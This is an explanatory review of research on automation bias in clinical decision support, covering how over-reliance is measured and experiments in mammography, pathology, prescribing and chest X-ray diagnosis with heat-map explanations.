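# Automation bias in clinical decision support, and whether explanations keep physicians engaged

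## Automation bias and how it is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a drug warning. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. It matters in medicine because physicians sometimes follow incorrect advice and make errors they would not have made alone. Developers often propose explanations as the remedy. The software gives reasons for its advice, in the hope that physicians will check them. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether physicians do check the reasons or simply find the advice easier to accept because of them.

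Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, noted that clinical decision support tools tend to improve both practitioners' performance and clinical outcomes, but that researchers knew relatively little about how inaccurate output affects clinicians. Removing the tools would therefore eliminate their benefits as well as their errors.

### From aviation to medicine

Research on automation bias began in aviation, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, an article on automated decisions in public administration. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues had pilots respond to an engine fire in a flight simulator. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of the pilots who used it complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the recommendation. Among pilots with a traditional checklist,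 25% made the same mistake. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues, who drew the general lesson from aviation that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or to process all the information they have.

Researchers had mostly studied automation bias separately from complacency, in which an operator stops monitoring an automated process closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) focused on healthcare in *Automation bias*, a systematic review of 74 papers. They judged the bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields"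 and found that its strength varied with factors including the user's cognitive style, trust, confidence and experience.

Both reviews are older than the image classifiers and language models that most current experiments use. The claim about training has some newer support, but it is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. Half received ordinary suggestions from a language model, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of six written cases. The physicians who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it included no untrained physicians, so it doesn't show whether they would have done worse.

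### Errors and reliance

A commission error is doing something wrong because the system advised it. For example, *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted a computer's wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to treat the rhythm and prevent clotting. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines the term more narrowly, requiring that the clinician already has information that contradicts the advice. The atrial fibrillation example fits this definition too, because the clinicians could read the electrocardiogram tracing themselves.

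An omission error occurs when a reader misses something because the system did not flag it. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The sample of readers was small, and the researchers deliberately included extra cases that the system got wrong, so the size of the drop will not carry over to ordinary screening. The drop is consistent with *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, which describes automation bias as reportedly strongest when the machine indicates that a case is normal.

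Over-reliance means following wrong advice. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when a physician dismisses a diagnosis because it contradicts a first impression. That may have happened in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and those with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested possible reasons for this gap, including that physicians had dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test any of them.

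Deference means adopting the system's answer because the system gave it, whether or not the answer is right. A physician who studies a scan carefully and reaches the same wrong conclusion as the software has not deferred, but still counts as over-reliant. A researcher who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether a physician deferred or reached the same answer independently, which is much of why automation bias is hard to measure.

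### Attention and anchoring

One common explanation for why trained physicians accept a wrong answer that the evidence on the screen contradicts is that their attention is limited. Monitoring a system that is nearly always right yields little, so people attend to other things. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They concluded that automation bias depends on similar attentional processes. In medicine, according to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, users are least likely to catch an error when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when their shift is ending.

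The other account is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees becomes their starting point and they adjust too little for later evidence. A physician who opens a case with "pneumonia" already on the screen may look at the whole image and still read an ambiguous shadow as pneumonia. Sánchez contrasts two patterns of reliance. In one, the clinician forms hypotheses first and treats the system's output as one piece of evidence. In the other, the clinician anchors on the output and defers to the system when they disagree with it. These patterns are conceptual, and no one has yet sorted real clinicians into them.

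If a lapse of attention causes the bias, physicians who receive advice should look less at the case, and a lighter workload should help. If anchoring causes it, they may look just as long but weigh what they see differently, and committing to an answer before seeing the advice should help. There is some evidence for each account. In the eye-tracking study, readers' gaze changed when the prompts were wrong, which fits a shift of attention. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Anchoring, or plain advice-taking under uncertainty, explains that result more easily, because a human expert's opinion is not an automated process that physicians neglect to monitor.

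Some over-reliance may come from physicians who have no better answer of their own, and "bias" may be the wrong word for it. A physician who cannot tell which of two diagnoses is correct, but knows that the system usually can, has a decent reason to follow it. Sánchez points out that checking a diagnosis may require much the same reasoning as reaching it, whereas an endoscopist can check a flagged polyp by looking at it. An experiment can detect this kind of over-reliance only if it also records what physicians decide without advice.

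### Explanations and the order of work

In this literature, an explanation is anything the system displays with its advice to show why it gave that advice. A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the image regions that most influenced the prediction. Similar cases are earlier patients with known diagnoses whose images or records resemble the current patient's. A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary sentences, which a language model may have generated. A confidence score is a numerical estimate of how likely the system's answer is to be correct.

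These displays do not necessarily show how the system reached its answer, because many are approximations computed after the prediction. Sánchez notes that small changes to the input can alter such an explanation and that different methods can produce contradictory explanations for the same prediction. A persuasive display could therefore raise a physician's trust without helping the physician tell right advice from wrong.

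When the physician sees the advice also matters. In a human-first design the physician records a judgement before seeing it, while in an AI-first design it is available from the start. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) describe the typical laboratory sequence in *Over-Relying on Reliance*: the clinician reviews a case, optionally gives a first assessment, and then decides with the prediction in view. Making the first assessment compulsory is also a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes the user think before accepting advice.

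### What researchers count

The simplest measure is adherence, the share of cases in which the physician's final answer matches the system's. An answer that differs is an override. Adherence means little unless it is measured separately for right advice, where high adherence is desirable, and wrong advice, where it is over-reliance. An explanation that helps physicians judge the advice should raise adherence when it is right or lower adherence when it is wrong, without worsening the other rate. If both rates rise, physicians have become more willing to agree, but this doesn't show that they judge the advice better.

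Even the split rates overstate the system's influence, since a physician who agrees with it might have given that answer anyway. Human-first studies address this by measuring how often physicians switch their answer after receiving advice that differs from it. A switch from wrong to right is the benefit developers hope for, while a switch from right to wrong is the clearest behavioural sign of automation bias, because the physician had already judged the case correctly alone. However, asking for a first answer may itself alter how the physician treats the advice. AI-first studies avoid that problem but have no first answer to compare, so they must rely on a control group or on the same physicians reading the cases without advice at another time.

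Final accuracy is the share of cases the physician gets right, with or without help. It is the measure closest to what patients care about, so many trials report it first.

None of these measures records whether the physician examined anything. To assess that, researchers look for signs of engagement, such as time spent on a case, information opened, eye movements, and the reasons a physician gives for a decision. Each sign needs careful interpretation. A physician may spend extra time reading the explanation instead of the patient's scan, for example. Warren and colleagues studied how explanations affect the use of evidence in an experiment with 208 crowdworkers, not clinicians, who judged factual claims. Participants could click to reveal the documents behind each AI verdict. They relied on those documents in every condition, but used them less when they also had a written explanation,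 and turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Physicians with a patient record may behave differently, but the experiment illustrates how people could read an explanation in place of the evidence it describes.

Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system. Stated trust is a poor substitute for any of the measures above, because trust is a willingness to rely on something, while reliance is actual behavior. Warren and colleagues observe that over-reliance can result from too much trust, but also from error or a wish to escape responsibility for the decision. A tired physician may trust the software very little and still click "accept". A general trust rating also combines trust in right and wrong advice, so a higher rating after an explanation is an improvement only if the system deserved it.

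### A hundred cases

An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. A system gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. Physicians follow 90% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. Their own answers are correct half the time when they override wrong advice and never when they override right advice. The developers then add an explanation, and physicians now follow 95% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice.

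| Outcome, out of 100 cases | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right advice followed: correct | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice overridden: wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed: wrong | 8 | 12 |
| Wrong advice overridden, physician correct | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong advice overridden, physician also wrong | 6 | 4 |
| **Total correct** | **78** | **80** |

With the explanation, accuracy rises from 78% to 80%, but physicians accept 12 of the system's errors instead of 8 and correct 4 instead of 6. The gain comes entirely from cases in which the system was right and physicians stopped rejecting its advice. A trial that reported only accuracy would count the explanation as a success, even though a physician who accepted all the advice without opening the record would also score 80%.

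The sum behind the table is short. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *a* the adherence to right advice, *w* the adherence to wrong advice, and *c* the share of overrides of wrong advice that are correct. Then

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*) × *c*.

Because *p* multiplies the first term, agreeing with a reliable system tends to raise accuracy, even when physicians agree without thinking. If the physicians behave exactly as before but the system is right in only 60 cases of 100, their accuracy is 66% without the explanation and 65% with it. The explanation has gone from helpful to harmful, and the break-even point is a system that is right two times in three. In an experiment, the researchers choose how often the system is right, and they may set that share far from clinical reality, as in a well-known mammography experiment where 12 of 40 suggestions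 were wrong.

Average accuracy therefore cannot show whether an explanation keeps physicians engaged. It also weights every error equally, although a missed cancer and a needless recall have very different consequences for a patient. Readers need at least the two adherence rates, reported separately, and some measure of engagement helps explain why those rates changed.

### An objection to counting reliance

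Sivaraman and colleagues think the field relies too heavily on such measures. They object that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the system's own task all assume that the user accepts or rejects an output and that the output is the decision. This often doesn't match clinical work, where a clinician may follow part of a treatment recommendation and leave the rest, depending on how urgent the case is. A binary score cannot record that. Advice scored as misleading in a laboratory study might in practice prompt another test or an early follow-up appointment, and the patient could end up better off. The system's place in the workflow also matters, because a recommendation that clinicians weigh carefully in a study may be superfluous in a hospital if it appears after they have entered the order.

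This is a strong objection to judging a tool's worth by how much physicians rely on it. It is a weaker objection to measuring reliance in order to learn what physicians do with a wrong answer, because that requires counting how often they adopt it. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep the measures, but ask for experiments that place the advice within the clinician's wider work, for example by letting radiologists write a free-text diagnosis as they would for a real patient. They also mention that clinicians can use an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or discuss it with a patient. Accept-or-reject scoring leaves out these uses, and an explanation may be useful for them even if it never changed the diagnosis.

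## Wrong suggestions in mammography, pathology and prescribing

The mammography experiment with 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is a striking example of how far advice can sway a specialist. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a purported AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale for breast imaging. Higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer, and the category guides whether a woman returns to routine screening or has a biopsy.

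### Mammograms with planted errors

Because the AI system was simulated, the researchers could choose which suggestions would be wrong. Real systems tend to fail on difficult images, where radiologists also struggle, so it is hard to tell whether a radiologist's error came from the wrong advice or the difficult image.

The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, as a few good weeks with a new tool would in a hospital. The error rate then jumped to 30%, far higher than the radiologists would have expected after such a start. Radiologists who knew this error rate might have checked the system more carefully, but rarer errors can be harder to catch. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often radiologists would follow wrong advice in practice, where the bias could be weaker or stronger.

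The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on whether the suggestion was right. The years of experience in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a news report on the experiment.

| Radiologists (average experience) | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced (2.8 years) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
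| Moderately experienced (5.4 years) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (15.2 years) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion on the 40 test mammograms would have rated 70% correctly. If the percentages in the table refer to those 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% correctly overall and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists thus did worse than if they had copied every suggestion, since they rejected a fair number of right suggestions and accepted most of the wrong ones.

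The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists may reflect both help from right suggestions and harm from wrong ones, and the abstract doesn't give the accuracy without suggestions needed to separate the two. If these radiologists would have rated 55% of mammograms correctly alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 25 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 35. If they would have rated only 40% correctly, the help was about 40 points and the harm about 20. The published figures are consistent with either case. They also don't show how many radiologists had the right category in mind and abandoned it, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest.

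The suggestions came with some explanation, since a screenshot in AuntMinnie's report shows a heat map with an option to turn it off. Dratsch and colleagues set out to measure the effect of wrong suggestions, not of the heat map, so their results are a starting point for later trials that vary the explanation.

### Prescribing with and without alerts

An experiment on drug alerts has the missing comparison. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, recruited 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree at Australian universities. Their average age was 24, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every case included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, and a clinical pharmacist rated the severity of these potential prescribing errors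 from significant to potentially lethal.

In three cases the students had no alerts. In three others the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine, and in the remaining three it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. Each alert named the supposed problem, gave details and linked to a standard drug handbook. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that "you should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference."

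| Alerts | Dangerous medicine missed | Safe medicine withheld |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Without alerts, the students missed about half of the dangerous medicines. Correct alerts prevented most of these omissions, but with incorrect alerts the students missed 29 more dangerous medicines per 100 cases than they did without help. They also withheld the safe medicine in nearly two-thirds of cases with a false alarm, a commission error that was otherwise rare. If a missed danger and a withheld medicine count equally, these figures imply that alerts reduce total mistakes only when they are right in more than about two-thirds of cases. In a real system, though, an alert can miss a danger without raising a false alarm, or the reverse.

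The students also overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of the cases with such alerts, often explaining that the patient needed it or already took it. Those who overrode false alarms commonly wrote that the handbook listed no such problem. Checking the handbook could therefore expose a wrong alert, but most students did not catch it despite being told to check.

That result casts some doubt on the usual remedies. Dratsch told AuntMinnie that hospitals could display the system's confidence, teach users about its reasoning and make sure they feel accountable for their decisions. Lyell and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to reduce the bias and found little success from training people about it, exposing them to automation failures or prompting them to verify the automation's output.

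Checking the relevant information may not prevent errors. Lyell and colleagues cite two laboratory studies by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in which some participants followed wrong advice even though they had opened all the information they needed to reject it. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing". Lyell and colleagues did not test for it among their students, and other studies they cite found that people who check less make more commission errors. The effect still matters for anyone who measures engagement by counting clicks, because a log would record that a person opened the right page even if that person then made the error.

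All these errors happened in simulations, where no patient could be harmed. Clinicians treating real patients accepted the wrong electrocardiogram readings described earlier much less often than the students followed false alarms, but the two figures are hard to compare because the clinicians were already qualified.

### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Unlike the previous two experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) recorded what participants thought before they saw the advice. The 28 participants all worked in pathology; 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, a number laboratories use to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. If the estimate is too high, the test may miss a mutation and the patient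 may receive the wrong treatment.

Participants first estimated every image without AI. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with a prediction from a working AI system. A 10-second countdown ran for half the images in each round. Rosbach and colleagues had trained the system on one set of breast cancer images and tested participants partly on images from two other sets, so it made the kind of mistakes a real tool makes on unfamiliar images. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images.

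An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the participant switched sides of this threshold to agree with the AI system. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 changes for the worse, 7% of all assisted estimates, as their rate of automation bias.

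That percentage understates the problem. The 560 estimates include many in which this error was impossible, because the AI system was right or the participant had already been wrong. The share of reversals must be higher among cases where a correct first answer was followed by a wrong prediction. However, the count of 38 may be too high, because estimating tumour cells by eye is notoriously inconsistent and no group repeated the task without AI. Some participants might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway.

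Average performance still improved with AI assistance. Without the countdown, the typical estimate's distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7. With the countdown, it fell from 15.3 points to 12.2. But when participants moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI system, they were wrong more often than right.

Time pressure did not increase the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 out of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues did not test this difference statistically because there were so few cases, and it could easily be due to a handful of images.

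They had better evidence on how much weight participants gave to the prediction. For each image, let *I* be the initial estimate, *A* the AI system's prediction and *F* the final estimate. Their measure is

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

Reliance is 0 if the participant keeps the first estimate and 1 if they adopt the prediction. Someone who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant difference.

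A score near 0.5 can be rational, because splitting the difference is a sensible way to combine two independent estimates that are about equally good. Here it looks like anchoring because participants also moved towards the prediction when it was worse than their own first estimate, although they moved less. This part of the experiment fits the idea from the previous section that people who are short of attention rely on the automation, but workload has not had consistent effects elsewhere. Lyell and colleagues interrupted their students with a dose calculation and found no change in automation bias. Longer cases with more medicines made no difference either, perhaps because they were hardly more difficult. Students without alerts missed nearly as many errors in the short cases. A countdown on a single image also does not closely reproduce the workload of a pathologist reading a full tray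 of slides over an afternoon.

Rosbach and colleagues showed participants similar example images and marked the cells the system had detected. They acknowledge that these explanations may have raised trust and reliance. Every participant saw the explanations, as in the mammography experiment, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### What experience protects against

In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to give the correct rating when the suggestion was wrong, but experience made almost no difference when it was right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, an experiment in radiography, had a similar result. Participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI decision and a heat map. Correct feedback improved accuracy by about 13 percentage points both among students and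 in the whole sample. Wrong feedback reduced students' accuracy by 9.6 points, twice the drop in the whole sample.

This could mean that experienced people know more and would have done better without any advice. A small experiment on brain scans makes that explanation less likely, at least for false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature, the readers performed much alike without it. The inexperienced and very experienced groups each rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable, and the moderately experienced group rated 18 unremarkable. After seeing the false mark, the inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 unremarkable and the moderately experienced 14, while the very experienced still rated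 19 unremarkable. The difference appeared only with the AI's advice, though nine readers are too few to settle the matter.

Dratsch and colleagues also found the clearest effect of experience with false alarms. When the system suggested too high a category, the average degree of bias was 4.0 among inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 among the moderately experienced and 1.2 among the very experienced.

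Experience may offer less protection when the system misses something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues report in *Automation bias in action* that the ten British screening readers in the eye-tracking study from the previous section had a median of 14 years' experience, yet still overlooked many of the cancers that the AI missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at those cases less often and for less time. The study had no group of novices, who might have done even worse. A plausible reason that experience helps more with false alarms is that they direct the reader to a particular spot, where an expert can recognise a harmless feature, whereas the AI marks no spot to check when it misses a cancer.

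Among the pathologists, reliance on the AI system fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-band scale of experience, or 0.18 from the lowest band (under 5 years) to the highest (over 15). Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the estimate is weak evidence about beginners. Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the system slightly less, but those who were more confident in their assisted estimates had relied on it more.

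That second pattern is worrying because a confident physician may seem to have checked the case thoroughly. Radiology residents described something like it in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. They gave mixed reasons for changing a rating after seeing AI output, including that it had shown them something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

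### When the outcomes contradict the advice

Experience might protect physicians partly because they see how their patients fare and learn which tools to distrust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians could learn this from outcomes alone. They used Prolific, an online survey platform, to recruit people who identified themselves as practising doctors, and analysed answers from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

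Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw only this label, chose whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

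The labels were unrelated to the drug's effect. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label, so the correct effectiveness rating was 50 for both groups. The physicians treated 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

The physicians' own decisions helped make the label look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of them received a drug that worked. A physician who compared overall recoveries would conclude that the AI system had been right. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients were untreated.

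That excuse did not apply in the second experiment, because the drug had no effect. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 78% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. In the less-treated group they typically saw about 11 treated patients and 19 untreated ones, which was a reasonable basis for noticing that the drug made no difference. Physicians who had treated more patients tended to rate the drug higher, as if they counted each recovery after a dose in its favour and mostly ignored recoveries without one.

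After seeing all 60 outcomes, the first group of physicians also rated the reliability of the AI classification. Their average rating was 3.65 out of 5, above the neutral midpoint. Neither this rating nor a physician's general attitude to AI predicted how strongly the labels affected treatment decisions, although Vinas and colleagues had expected AI enthusiasts to follow the labels more closely.

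It is less clear that AI was the cause. No group worked without labels or with labels from a human expert, and Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users with a classification they did not describe as AI-based. The second experiment also combines two errors, believing the label and believing that a useless drug works. Even without a computer's advice, people often make the second error when many patients recover on their own.

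The setting was artificial too. The physicians had no medical history to consult and knew nothing about the disease, so it was defensible to start by following the only clue they had. Vinas and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The objection explains the first few treatment decisions better than it explains the final ratings. The physicians rated how well the drug had worked after seeing whether each of 60 patients recovered.

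## Explanations beside wrong predictions in hospital care

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested the effect of the explanation itself, which the experiments on mammograms and tumour cells had not established. In this randomised trial with hospital clinicians, one group saw a heat map beside each AI prediction and the other saw the prediction alone. Some predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, to find out whether a heat map would help clinicians notice bad reasoning.

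### Models with a built-in bias

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news article by Malcom and Smith published by the research team's university, describes a study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read cases of real patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. Each case included the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause, and recommended treatment.

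The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to predictions with heat maps and 231 to predictions without them, according to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors. Each clinician received nine cases: two without AI, six with it and one with a colleague's advice. The model was biased in three of the six AI cases, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary of the trial.

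One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age and has nothing to do with infection. A clinician who understood the heat map therefore had a clue that something was wrong. Real models can acquire similar faults from their training data. Jenna Wiens, one of the senior researchers, gave the example of records in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on them could learn that being female lowers the risk.

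The researchers scored three assessments per case, one for each disease, and counted the share that were correct. A wrong diagnosis could therefore still earn partial credit. A clinician who named only heart failure when the patient had only pneumonia would get one of the three assessments right, for ruling out COPD. The accuracy figures in the table come from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, which reports 572 participants, although the two groups add up to 457.

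| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The changes from baseline combine the effects of the prediction and the heat map. Comparing the two groups of clinicians isolates the effect of the heat map, which added 1.5 points with the standard model and about 2.2 with the biased one. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports the second difference as 2.3 points, presumably from unrounded figures, and says it was not statistically significant.

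That difference is uncertain. Each clinician made nine assessments, three on each of three biased cases, for a total of about 2,000 per group. If these were all independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be roughly 3 points in either direction. The real margin is probably wider, because a clinician who trusts one prediction may well trust the next. The results are therefore consistent with the heat map helping by several points or doing slight harm. Even with the heat map, clinicians were 9.1 points less accurate than without any AI.

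Heat maps gave similarly small gains with both kinds of model. If the maps had exposed the biased models' reasoning, they should have helped far more in the biased cases. The gains look more like a general effect of having a marked image, or like chance.

One possible reason is that clinicians were not looking for bias. AuntMinnieEurope reports that two-thirds of them did not know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so they had little reason to see a bright patch over a bone as a warning.

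The trial also shows how an overall improvement can hide harm to one group of patients. Suppose a model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. On the figures above, clinicians with heat maps would do better overall than clinicians without AI as long as patients in the biased group made up less than about a third of the total. A hospital could then record an improvement while its patients over 80 received worse diagnoses. In an editorial on the trial, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues made a similar point about clinicians who defer to a model that works well only in some settings. They expected time pressure on the wards to compound the errors.

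### How a heat map is made

Grad-CAM, one common method for computing heat maps, uses the internal workings of a neural network that classifies images. The network passes an X-ray through many layers of filters. Near the end, it has reduced the image to a stack of coarse grids, often 7 cells by 7. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image, and the network combines the grids into a score for each diagnosis.

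To explain a pneumonia score, the software first calculates how much the score would change if the value in each cell changed slightly. It averages these effects across each grid, which gives a weight for that pattern. A positive weight means that more of the pattern raises the pneumonia score. The software then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell and replaces negative totals with zero:

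heat(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σ *w*ₖ × *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)),

where *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the strength of pattern *k* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*, *w*ₖ is the weight of that pattern, and the sum runs over all the patterns. Finally, the software stretches the small grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it, typically from blue for low values to red for high ones.

A simple network might detect just two patterns, haze in the lungs with a weight of 0.2 and thin bone with a weight of 0.8. In a cell over the lower lung, haze has a strength of 0.9 and thin bone is absent, so the heat is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. In a cell over the shoulder, thin bone has a strength of 0.7 and haze is absent, so the heat is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The shoulder appears about three times as hot as the lung, which correctly reflects that the network relies mostly on bone.

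However, a physician sees only the colours. The patterns in a real network have no names, and the heat map shows only where they are. A red shoulder could indicate thin bone, a cable or a label the radiographer placed in the corner of the image. To detect the age bias, the physician would have to work out that the model was responding to bone density, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that the clinician "has to understand what the explanation is communicating and the explanation itself."

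Many errors are even harder to detect from the explanation. Fluid from heart failure and infection from pneumonia can both cloud the lower lungs. If a model mistakes one for the other, the heat map still covers the cloudy area, where a physician would expect it to be. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* describes a similar problem with explanations that list the most influential patient data, because the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap.

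The heatmap can also look more definite than the calculation behind it. In a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers a seventh of the image's width, so the smooth outline of a red patch comes mostly from stretching the grid to fit the image. Software commonly scales the colours separately for each image, so the highest value appears red even when the model barely favours the diagnosis.

Developers can recognize a model's shortcuts more easily than physicians can because they can compare many patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from records of a priest's visit. A developer reviewing the whole model can see that this is a poor basis for prediction, since it might fail if visiting habits changed. A physician sees only one patient and one explanation. If the model predicts pneumonia because a patient is 80, the patient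 may well have pneumonia anyway, so a physician who spots the shortcut still has to decide whether the prediction is right.

### Arrows that pointed at the right place

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from an experiment with a similar aim. The researchers recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have much less training in it than radiologists. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-ray cases with a suggested diagnosis. In half of the cases, chosen at random, arrows on the X-ray showed the area that led to the diagnosis. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

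The analysis excluded two cases, one because the X-ray was normal and had nothing to mark and the other because of a technical fault. In the remaining six, arrows improved non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.7 points, a statistically significant difference. Radiologists improved by 3.4 points, which was not significant. With arrows and advice labeled as coming from AI, non-radiologists got 87% right, compared with 88% for radiologists who had no arrows and believed the advice came from a colleague.

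The title emphasizes non-experts slightly more than the figures support. Their improvement of 5.7 points is not clearly larger than the radiologists' 3.4, and the published regression did not test whether arrows helped one group more than the other. The radiologists also had less room to improve. Gaube and colleagues note that even the radiologists seemed to benefit from arrows in the hardest case.

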